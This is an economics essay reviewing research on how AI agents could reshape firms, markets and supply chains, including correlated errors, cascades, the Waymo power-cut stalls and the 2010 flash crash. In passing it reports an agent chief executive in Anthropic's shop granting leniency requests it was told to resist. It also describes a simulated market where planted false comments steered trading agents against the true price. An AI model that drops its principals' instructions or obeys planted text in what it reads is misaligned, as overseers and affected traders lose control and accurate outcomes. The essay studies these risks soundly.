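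It is harder to predict whether firms will buy in more work or do more themselves, because agents could also make it cheaper to manage work inside a firm. Suppose a supermarket can pack a bag of salad for £1.06 and spend 4p on managing the work, or pay a packer £1.00 and spend 12p on dealing with it. The supermarket should pack its own, which costs £1.10 rather than £1.12. If agents halve both coordination costs, the totals become £1.08 and £1.06, and the supermarket should buy from the packer. If agents halve only the cost of managing, it should keep packing its own. As both coordination costs approach zero, the work goes to whoever can pack salad most cheaply. That might well be one very large packer, so making it cheaper for firms to deal with each other would not necessarily lead to many small firms.

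Agents could also make new kinds of trade possible. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild expects gains from small, frequent deals that would cost too much if a person had to take part. A grower might sell three spare crates of lettuce this way. Shahidi and colleagues point to deferred acceptance, a method for matching two groups that dates from 1962. Each grower would apply to its favourite packer. Packers would provisionally keep the applications they liked best and reject the rest, and rejected growers would apply to their next choice until none had a packer left to try. Then no grower and packer would both prefer each other to the partners they had. The method requires firms to rank a long list of possible partners, which is tedious for people but might be easy for agents.

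The history of the internet is a reason for caution. Price differences between sellers largely survived the arrival of easy online search, which many economists had expected to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they gave up more for each hour spent searching. Agents would remove that obstacle. But sellers can also make products harder to compare or hide part of the price, and better agents would give them more reason to do so. Platforms can also refuse to deal with outside agents, and Rothschild warns that those that do could keep their customers locked in and take most of the gains.

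Easier searching also creates more work for the people being contacted. Once AI can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers may receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. Wholesalers could have the same problem. If 1,000 cafés each ask 30 wholesalers about an order, the wholesalers receive 30,000 enquiries and make 1,000 sales. Software could answer most of them, but not those that require somebody to check the stock in person, such as the condition of the lettuce. A small charge would reduce the number of enquiries. At 5p each, asking all 30 wholesalers costs £1.50, so a café would ask fewer unless its order was large. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge agents for access. Congestion looks manageable as long as somebody can set the charge.

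### Firms without human limits

Agents might instead give very large firms an advantage. Hadfield and Koh observe that the limits on a firm's growth seem to come from people, who communicate slowly, cannot put everything they know into words, and may shirk if nobody checks on them. Agents can pass on information almost instantly, and developers may be able to design them not to shirk. A firm that has trained one good buying agent can also run ten thousand copies of it. If this is right, a fully automated firm could grow far larger than any firm today.

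Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop that would speed this up. Agents generate data as they work, and the firm uses the data to improve every copy, so costs fall as output grows. They also cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries. A single company might then automate an industry internally, with little trade between agents of different firms.

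Current agents do not fit these premises well. Teams lose information whenever one agent summarises its work for another, and the chief executive agent in Anthropic's office shop approved most of the requests for leniency that it was supposed to resist. A firm would still have to pay for checking, because nobody can be sure what goal an agent is pursuing. Better training might fix much of this, but it would not settle whether one organisation could ever know enough to run an industry, which economists were debating long before computers were available.

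### Hayek and the planning debate

In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist planner could not allocate machines and land efficiently, because they would have no real prices without private owners to trade them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. In Lange's scheme, the board raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus, and the managers of state firms decide how much to make at those prices.

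Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that good decisions depend on facts scattered among many people, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty or who has surplus stock. These facts change quickly, and some are hard to put into words. Hayek concluded that no planner could gather them in time, so decisions should stay with the people on the spot, who can take account of everyone else's situation through prices.

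Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think powerful AI weakens this argument in two places. Digital records and machine learning turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and AI can process far more of it than a person can. In their formal model, a chain has *N* cafés, each with a local manager, and a headquarters that can handle *K* of them at once. Directing the cafés together multiplies the value of extra effort by *λ*. A manager who works without headquarters gets only a fraction *α* of what the same effort would be worth with its help. Central ownership is certain to be better if

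*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 similar cafés and an *α* of 0.2, joint direction must make effort more than 2.4 times as valuable to justify central ownership if headquarters can handle only 50 of them. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, about 1.2 times is enough. This assumes that managers' knowledge can move to headquarters. If it can't, the model's result is consistent with Hayek's view, and managers should own their cafés because ownership gives them more reason to learn what their customers like.

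Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the argument with older cases. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields used software at its head office to set when its cookie shops mixed dough, called in extra staff and handed out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store stocked. These cases show that a head office can take over decisions that once seemed to need someone on the spot. But Mrs. Fields and Walmart were each a single firm in a market, and could see the prices at which other firms traded.

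Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* points out that AI may also move knowledge outwards from the centre. In a franchise, a manual already covers many local decisions, while headquarters holds unwritten knowledge of marketing and supply chains. AI might give an independent café the forecasting and stock control of a chain. Goldfarb also expects powerful AI to spread widely, as personal computers and the internet did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but they expect the gains from coordination to favour the centre when local decisions depend heavily on each other. Neither side has measured which effect is larger.

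Part of Hayek's case would hold even if a planner could record everything, because some knowledge doesn't exist until someone makes an offer. A grower may not know the lowest price she would accept for her last field of lettuce until a buyer makes her an offer. Shoppers can't reliably say what they would pay for purple carrots. Walmart's sales data are useful because they record what people chose at real prices. A planner could post prices and watch what people bought, roughly as Lange proposed, but it would have no rivals to learn from, and growers would have a reason to overstate their costs. Walker, in *Context Engineering*, makes the related point that someone must still decide what an AI system needs to know.

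A planner would also depend on people continuing to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models an economy in which people's efforts to learn add to a shared stock of knowledge. In the model, if agents' advice becomes accurate enough and people respond by making much less effort, the shared knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person still gets good advice. The result is theoretical, but something similar could happen in the salad trade. Growers who left everything to their agents might stop walking their fields, and the agents would lose their best source of information about a new pest.

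Learned models therefore seem to strengthen the case for larger firms, with more planning inside them, much more than the case for replacing an industry's markets with a single plan.

### Weak links

Suppose it takes 100 hours to get a new salad from the first idea to the shelf, and agents reduce 95 of those hours to nothing. The remaining five hours limit the speedup to 20 times, however good the agents are at the other steps. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Economists call the remaining steps weak links because they limit total output even when the other steps go well.

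Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build weak links into a model of economic growth. The model's most important parameter is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At 0, firms need tasks in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, unlimited output of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily machines substitute for labour. Those studies give estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit on *σ*. They also note that computers' share of income in American business has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if other tasks were limiting the gains from computing.

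If machines could do, without limit, the tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

The results depend heavily on *σ*.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |
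| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The estimate also assumes that nothing else changes, so people whose tasks disappear do not move to the tasks that remain. If people started out doing every task, moving them all to the last 5% would multiply output by another 20, so total output would rise about 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Retraining on that scale would be very hard, but even partial success would raise the estimate a lot.

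The formula also applies to coordination in one sector. If coordination makes up 10% of the cost of bagged salad, unlimited coordination would raise output by less than 5% when *σ* is 0.3. But the formula treats coordination as a task like picking or packing, whereas good coordination also reduces waste. If a fifth of the lettuce goes to waste and better ordering halves that, shops sell 90 heads out of every 100 instead of 80, a gain of 12.5%. The case for automating coordination may rest more on reducing waste than on saving the wages of buyers and planners.

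Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures for the American economy. In the first, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate estimated for private business since 1950. Growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, every industry behaves like the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

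These figures come from a preliminary draft, and one of the main inputs is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly firms had automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". Based on those estimates, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

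The weak-links argument can hold even if AI is very capable. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s and are not 100 million times more productive. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones expects AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

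Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Forecasts also depend on when automation is expected to arrive. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. On the other side, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that even in an economy that eventually automates everything, the share of tasks done by people shrinks more and more slowly. If it took ten years to fall from 20% to 10%, it might take another twenty to reach 5%.

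### When every step has to be good

One bad step can also ruin the rest, so quality matters as well as speed. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one very poor result spoils the product. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* illustrates this with a drummer who spoils a performance by being only mostly on the beat.

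Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others. Say a supermarket planner divides the day equally between four tasks and does each to a quality of 0.8. Together they come to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A machine that does one of them to a quality of only 0.75 looks like a bad buy. But if the extra time lets the planner do the other three to a quality of 0.87, the total is

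0.75 × 0.87³ ≈ 0.49

The supermarket gains by automating a task that the machine does worse than the planner does. Gans and Goldfarb also show that automating several tasks together can pay even when automating them one at a time would not, so a sector might change little for years and then a lot at once. Because automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, the people who do them may earn more.

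### The last person in the chain

Weak links delay the gains from automation, but they also increase the reward for automating the remaining work. Automating 90% of the work makes it 10 times faster, 95% makes it 20 times faster, and 97.5% makes it 40 times faster. The remaining person is then the slowest part of the chain. Customers will switch to faster chains if they can, so competition gives firms a reason to remove that person. Andrew Critch extends this argument to whole networks of automated companies.

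In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that the steps AI performs within a job tend to come in unbroken runs, and that AI is more likely to perform a step if it already performs an adjacent one. Handing work between people and software takes effort, which firms can avoid by automating the step in between. The same may be true of handoffs between firms, though the study did not test them.

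The economic pressure to automate the steps people still do depends partly on whether speed is worth anything. If two agents agree a lettuce order in two minutes and a manager takes an hour to approve it, the delay does no harm as long as the lorry still leaves at eight. An advertising auction that lasts a tenth of a second is too fast for a person to take part. Quality matters too. In O-ring production, where a mistake in one step can spoil all the others, a slow check by a person is worth keeping if it catches such mistakes.

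Firms can also reduce people's role without ending it. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which the AI decided alone whenever it was confident enough and people were involved otherwise. This worked almost as well as any arrangement could. A supermarket that did this might have its buyers approve 20 unusual orders a day instead of 2,000 ordinary ones. Competition would then put much less pressure on the supermarket to automate the remaining 20 approvals than it did with the 2,000, because most deliveries would no longer have to wait for a buyer.

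### Plant, law and slow adoption

Better decisions cannot make lettuce grow much faster or fix a slaughterhouse's shortage of workers. An industry's output also depends on its buildings and machines, the law, and people's habits, all of which change slowly. On this argument, even excellent agents would take a long time to transform a sector.

The law is an obstacle to dealings between firms. Hadfield and Koh note that agents have no legal identity, and that courts seldom hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor control. A grower has little reason to rely on an agent's promise to buy 500 crates if it is unclear who pays when the agent breaks it. Governments could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for it, but that would need new liability rules.

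Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Gwern's *‘tech economics’ directory* includes a note with a similar explanation: companies use people as their basic building block, so they have to rethink their processes before they can get much out of automation. Rothschild describes three rough stages in which firms first use agents to help with existing tasks, then shift people's time to other tasks, and finally rebuild the work around agents.

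The evidence from 2026 so far fits both slow adoption and weak links. Agents have improved quickly, and McKinsey's survey found many more large firms scaling them, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings hardly moved. Comparing firms that have already rebuilt their work around agents with their rivals could help tell the two explanations apart. The rebuilt firms should be far ahead if slow adoption is the main problem, but only a little ahead if weak links are.

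Slow adoption is a reason to expect a sector to automate later, but little reason to expect that it never will. A sector can automate without its existing firms changing if new firms can replace them, and Shahidi and colleagues expect some markets to be built for agents from the start. Gwern adds that a crisis can make firms suddenly adopt technology that has been available for years.

### Haulage and house renovation

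The case for automating a sector is strongest where poor coordination wastes a lot, where records and prices already contain most of the necessary knowledge, and where the work people still do does not slow everything else down. Firms also need a reason to adopt compatible systems. Road haulage and house renovation both waste a lot through poor coordination but differ in almost every other way.

A haulier can now follow every lorry on a screen, though Hayek used half-empty journeys as an example of knowledge that only people on the spot could have. If agents cut the share of miles that lorries run empty from 25% to 15%, the same lorries and drivers carry about 13% more. People can still do the driving, because a driver on one road does not delay the planning of loads on another. A load is easy to describe, and within a day or so everyone knows whether it arrived. The hard part is that rival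 hauliers would have to swap loads, which means revealing where they have spare room. They could swap through an exchange that shows only the offers, and firms would have a reason to join because those that stayed out would compete with rivals whose lorries were fuller.

In house renovation, the plasterer waits for the electrician, who is waiting for a delivery. If four weeks of a ten-week job are spent waiting, perfect scheduling would cut it to six. But nobody knows whether the old wiring is dangerous until an electrician opens the wall, and every surprise like this changes the schedule for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building among the tasks that people will probably do for at least several decades. Most of the firms are small, and each house has different problems. Once the electrician reports what is behind the wall, agents could rebook the plasterer and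 reorder the cable much faster than a builder could by phone, which might save a week or two.

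## Errors that similar agents make at the same time

The economic case for automating a sector mostly assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Independent mistakes mostly cancel out in the total, as with the cafés' lettuce orders, but a hundred similar agents might all order too much on the same day. These are correlated errors, which several agents make in the same direction at the same time.

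Competing firms can end up with similar agents without planning to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a developer trains a general model, other companies adapt it for particular uses, and ordinary firms buy the result. Two supermarkets could therefore buy ordering agents from different vendors that run on the same model. The supermarkets may never hear about weaknesses that the developer knows of, partly because suppliers keep them confidential. The choice of models is also narrow. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites estimates that one company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and that three companies received 88% of what businesses spent on access to models.

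Different developers train their models on overlapping text, then use similar methods to train them to give answers that people like. Agents built on these models also read the same news. If a trade website wrongly reported that disease had ruined the Spanish lettuce crop, agents built on different models could all rush to buy lettuce.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten choices, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes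 more often, even when they came from different companies.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so models that agree on the right answer can be counted as making the same error. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong, including one that they all answered the same way. Some of those questions may have been faulty.

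Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and good recruiters would have rejected them too. But a small grower whose records most models misread could be shut out of every supermarket in the same way, and no single supermarket would notice anything wrong.

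### Why adding agents does not remove a shared error

Suppose *N* agents each make an error with variance *σ*², and any two agents' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the total error has a term for every agent and a term for every ordered pair of agents:

variance of the total = *Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*²

Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

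variance of the average = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

The first term shrinks as *N* grows. The second does not contain *N*, so it stays the same however many agents there are.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured these quantities for language models that made trading decisions. They found a *σ*² of 0.021 and a *ρσ*² of 0.010, which makes *ρ* about 0.48. For eight agents the variance is

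(0.021 − 0.010)/8 + 0.010 ≈ 0.0114

If the eight agents' errors were independent, the variance of their average would be 0.021/8, or about 0.0026. With correlated errors, averaging a million agents would still leave a variance of 0.010, roughly the same as averaging two independent agents.

In the earlier example, 10,000 cafés each want 12 crates of lettuce, and their agents are typically off by 3 crates. With independent errors, the total was off by about 0.25%. With a *ρ* of 0.48, it would typically be off by 17%. Even a *ρ* of 0.01, which would be hard to detect by comparing two agents, would put it off by 2.5%. Growers could correct for the error if every agent always ordered one crate too many, but not if the shared error may be too high one day and too low the next.

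### A simulated share market

Ross and colleagues got their figures by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios, which varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions, and the gap between a share's price and its underlying value. They averaged five answers from each model, subtracted the part that the gap explained, and compared the remainders. A remainder is not always a mistake, because listening to analysts can be sensible.

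Pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests had more similar remainders. After adjusting for ability, the researchers found no significant effect of having the same provider. Both results come from only 21 pairs, which are not independent evidence because each model belongs to six of them.

Ross and colleagues then put copies of one model into a simulated market for a single share, together with traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and all the agents saw a noisy signal of it. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. In markets with no random traders, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly because the models differed in how strongly they traded when they saw a gap. The agents' similar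 behavior did no harm when their information was sound.

In the next experiment, every agent read eight comments each round, all claiming that the signal overstated the share's value by 25% to 30%. When only language models traded, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as when only random traders did. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was neutral, but with the false comments that fell to 68% of orders for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest ability scores of the three.

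The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured obedience. People who believed the comments would have moved the price the wrong way too. Each market contained copies of one model, and the researchers ran each setting only three to five times, so the results cannot show whether a mixture of models would have done better. A real market would also have traders with evidence of their own. After a false report that a food-poisoning scare had wiped out demand for lettuce, a shop that was still selling out every afternoon could ignore the report and buy cheaply.

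### Shared rules can matter more than shared models

Kohli's simulation of automated wealth management separates the effects of shared models from those of shared rules. Each client has an agent that forms a view of 20 American shares, checks the risk and trades. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market. They follow written rules instead of running on language models, but Kohli based the correlation between their views partly on figures from Ross and colleagues. With today's concentration of providers, the agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many agents there are.

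Spreading agents across several providers limits the damage when one provider's model goes wrong, but does nothing about false news that every provider receives. When Kohli fed a false, pessimistic signal to the largest provider, which served 80% of the agents, the market fell by 1.05%. The same signal to one of ten equal providers caused a fall of 0.19%. When every provider received the signal, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3% under both arrangements.

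Similar views also made agents crowd into the same individual shares, but the selling across the whole market came from risk rules. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices began to swing more, and 30% halved them after a client had lost 15%. Agents with different views still sold together because they measured the same price swings in the same way. Similar views did not cause the market-wide selling, because an agent that dislikes one share usually buys another.

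Kohli compared remedies by the size of the market falls that agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Remedy | Change in the size of severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| Views based more on each client's circumstances | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | 0% to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading on heavy days | −35% |
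| Different risk rules for different agents | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Adding random noise to make the agents less alike made them trade up to 11 times as much and left clients worse off. When Kohli combined the three remedies that worked, clients were not measurably worse off. These results come from one author's simulations, which leave out investors who might buy what the agents were selling, so price falls in real markets could be smaller.

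Ordering agents could have the same problem. Suppose the agents of ten supermarkets all order 50% more salad once the forecast reaches 27°C. If the forecast rises from 26°C to 28°C, packers get ten enlarged orders in one day, even if every agent runs on a different model. If the supermarkets' thresholds were 23°C, 24°C and so on up to 32°C, the same rise would trigger only two enlarged orders. But the supermarket with the highest threshold would run out of salad on a 30°C day. Spreading purchases over five days would also work less well for salad than for shares, because salad for a hot Saturday has to arrive by Saturday.

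### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in traffic for an answer.

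During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data cited by city officials in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one of them at the substation.

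Waymo has about 70 dispatchers on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars. Seventy dispatchers may well be enough if cars need help at different times, but if a tenth of the fleet needed help at once, there would be three or four cars for each dispatcher. CBS News also reports that cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, so a shortage of dispatchers may not fully explain the cars' difficulties.

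Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff have to move the cars in the right order to clear a jam like that, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Each car read the lights correctly and requested help as a precaution, which had worked in smaller power cuts. This time it failed because many copies of the same software sent requests to the same people at the same time. A fleet of ordering agents that refers unusual orders to a few human buyers could fail in the same way in a week when every order is unusual.

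Having one program in every car also made the fault easier to fix, because Waymo could send the whole fleet an update with information about power cuts. Other emergencies can still stop several cars at once. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets.

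### Diversity as a remedy

Firms that want to avoid making the same mistakes as their rivals could buy from a different supplier. Ross and colleagues found no effect from this, but they tested only seven models and could easily have missed one. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a modest effect in a larger study of 349 models. When two models of average accuracy from the same company and with the same architecture were both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer roughly 54% of the time. For two models that shared neither, the figure would be about 40%, still three times the rate expected by chance.

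Kohli's formula similarly implies that if every agent had a different provider, their views would be as varied as those of 3.5 independent investors instead of two. The remaining correlation comes from what models have in common across providers. Ross and colleagues explain that mixing models can remove errors caused by a model's design and training, but leaves those caused by the agents' shared surroundings. In their market, agents started with the same amounts of cash and shares, so they tended to run out at the same time whatever model they used.

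Diversity can also make the total less accurate. Suppose the best model's lettuce orders are typically off by 3 crates and a rival model's by 4, and all copies of a model make the same error. If every café uses the best model, the average order is off by 3 crates. If half of them switch and the two models' errors are unrelated, it is off by

√(3² + 4²)/2 = 2.5

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, close to what Ross and colleagues measured, the figure is 3.04, slightly worse than if nobody had switched. It would fall to 2.9 if only a quarter of the cafés switched. Those cafés would be accepting a worse agent to benefit growers and other cafés, and few would volunteer. Ross and colleagues likewise argue that every firm has a reason to pick the most capable model it can get. A firm could avoid depending on one model by running several, but it would have to test and repair them all.

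Giving agents different information may be more useful. In Kohli's main version, 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from the client's own circumstances. Raising that to 80%, without changing any provider, would by the same formula make the views as varied as those of six independent investors. A café's agent could rely more on the café's own bookings and leftovers than on trade news. Using more local information would not stop agents from following the same rule at the same time, and in the simulation it made market-wide selling slightly worse. A sector would probably need both local information and varied rules, as well as enough staff for the days when every agent asks for help.

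Firms could measure how correlated their agents are without showing one another their orders. Each firm would subtract its usual order from its agent's order and divide the result by the typical size of such differences. Kohli describes an encrypted way to add up figures like these without revealing any firm's number. With 100 independent agents, the square of the total would average 100, compared with about 4,850 if *ρ* were 0.48. A real heatwave would also push every order up at once, so somebody would still have to work out whether the agents were right to move together.

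## How one failure spreads to linked firms

Correlated errors can hit many firms on the same day even if the firms never deal with each other. In a cascade, each failure makes the next more likely, so trouble at one firm can reach others that did nothing wrong. A cascade that goes far enough may stop the whole sector from working, a danger known as systemic risk. Failures can spread through supply, as when a packer that gets no lettuce cannot supply its shops. They can also spread when agents see other firms pulling out of a deal and pull out too, or when firms with nothing else in common rely on the same computing service.

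### Firms that need each other's products

In March 2000, a fire at a Philips semiconductor plant left Ericsson without parts for its mobile phones. Ericsson lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the business. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) cites both cases and models how such failures spread.

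In their model, each firm needs *m* different inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. Every link to a supplier works with probability *x*, and fails if, say, a shipment is late or the supplier misunderstands the order. To produce anything, a firm needs at least one working link for every input, and the supplier at the other end must be able to produce too. If a share *r* of suppliers can produce, any one of them delivers with probability *xr*, and all *n* fail to deliver with probability (1 − *xr*)^*n*. In a very long chain, firms are in the same position as their suppliers, so the same *r* applies to both:

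*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*)^*m*

Take a packer that needs lettuce and printed bags and has two suppliers for each, so *m* and *n* are both 2. Write *y* for *xr*, the chance that a given supplier delivers. Since 1 − (1 − *y*)² equals *y*(2 − *y*), the equation becomes *y*/*x* = *y*²(2 − *y*)². Unless *y* is zero, this simplifies to

1/*x* = *y*(2 − *y*)²

The right-hand side is largest when *y* = 2/3, where it equals 2/3 × (4/3)² = 32/27. If 1/*x* is larger, the only solution is zero. The collapse point is therefore *x* = 27/32, or about 84%. At that point *r* is 2/3 × 32/27 = 64/81, so 79% of firms can still produce. If links become even slightly less reliable, the share falls to zero.

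Real supply chains have a limited number of stages. The model begins with firms that need no special inputs and always work. The formula gives the share of working firms at each later stage.

| Chance that each link works | After 5 stages | After 10 stages | Very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | 0% |
| 75% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota traced its suppliers back to the tenth level and still had not finished. In a supply chain that long, the share of working firms falls steeply as reliability declines, though not all at once. A drop in reliability from 85% to 80% cuts that share by half.

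The cliff disappears if each firm needs only one special input, or if firms can buy from any working supplier. In the second case, if links work 80% of the time, (1 − 0.2²)² = 92% of firms can produce, however long the chain. Firms can buy ordinary lettuce almost this freely, but not bags printed for one supermarket. Agents that can find and approve a new supplier within hours might let firms buy more goods this way.

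### More reliable links or fewer spare suppliers

Agents could also make existing links more reliable by chasing late orders and catching misunderstandings. Whether that makes a sector safer depends on how firms respond. In a model by Elliott and colleagues, firms choose how much to spend on reliability, and they spend too little because they bear only their own losses. A packer's failure, for example, also hurts its customers' customers. And when the packer's suppliers are already dependable, it can save money by investing less in its own reliability.

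Over a range of reliability costs, the firms in the model end up at the collapse point, where a small general fall in reliability stops production. A central planner would never put them there. Within that range, lowering the cost does not move firms away from the collapse point, so agents would have to make reliability much cheaper before the sector became safe. Elliott and colleagues prove this for firms with three or more inputs, and their numerical tests suggest it also holds for two.

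An agent told to cut costs might instead drop a supplier that rarely gets an order. By the same calculation, having a third supplier for each input lowers the collapse point from 84% to about 65%. Suppose agents raise the reliability of links from 80% to 93%, and every firm then drops its third supplier. On an ordinary day, the share of working firms rises from 98.0% to 98.6%. But if a computer fault knocks out one link in eight, about 90% of the firms in the old chain keep working, while the new chain collapses if it is long enough.

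Elliott and colleagues' model does not let firms choose their number of possible suppliers, so it cannot predict whether agents would keep or drop a supplier. An agent that sees only its own firm's costs has a good reason to drop one, because most of the added risk falls on other firms.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the US futures and share regulators. On an already bad day for markets, a large investor set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of future that tracks the S&P 500 index. According to the report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

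The 9% limit made the program sell slowly when trading was slow, but trading volume did not measure how much anyone wanted to buy. High-frequency traders used software to buy the contracts and quickly resell them to one another, which raised the volume. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If these traders then resell the same contracts until volume reaches 150,000 in a minute, the program sells 13,500, although no new buyer has appeared.

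In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes these figures from the official report, and adds that buy orders had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. The lack of buyers then spread from futures to individual shares. The Dow Jones fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

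At 2:45 pm the futures exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price rose, even though the large investor's program kept selling (Pulsewave Trading, 2010, summarizing the report).

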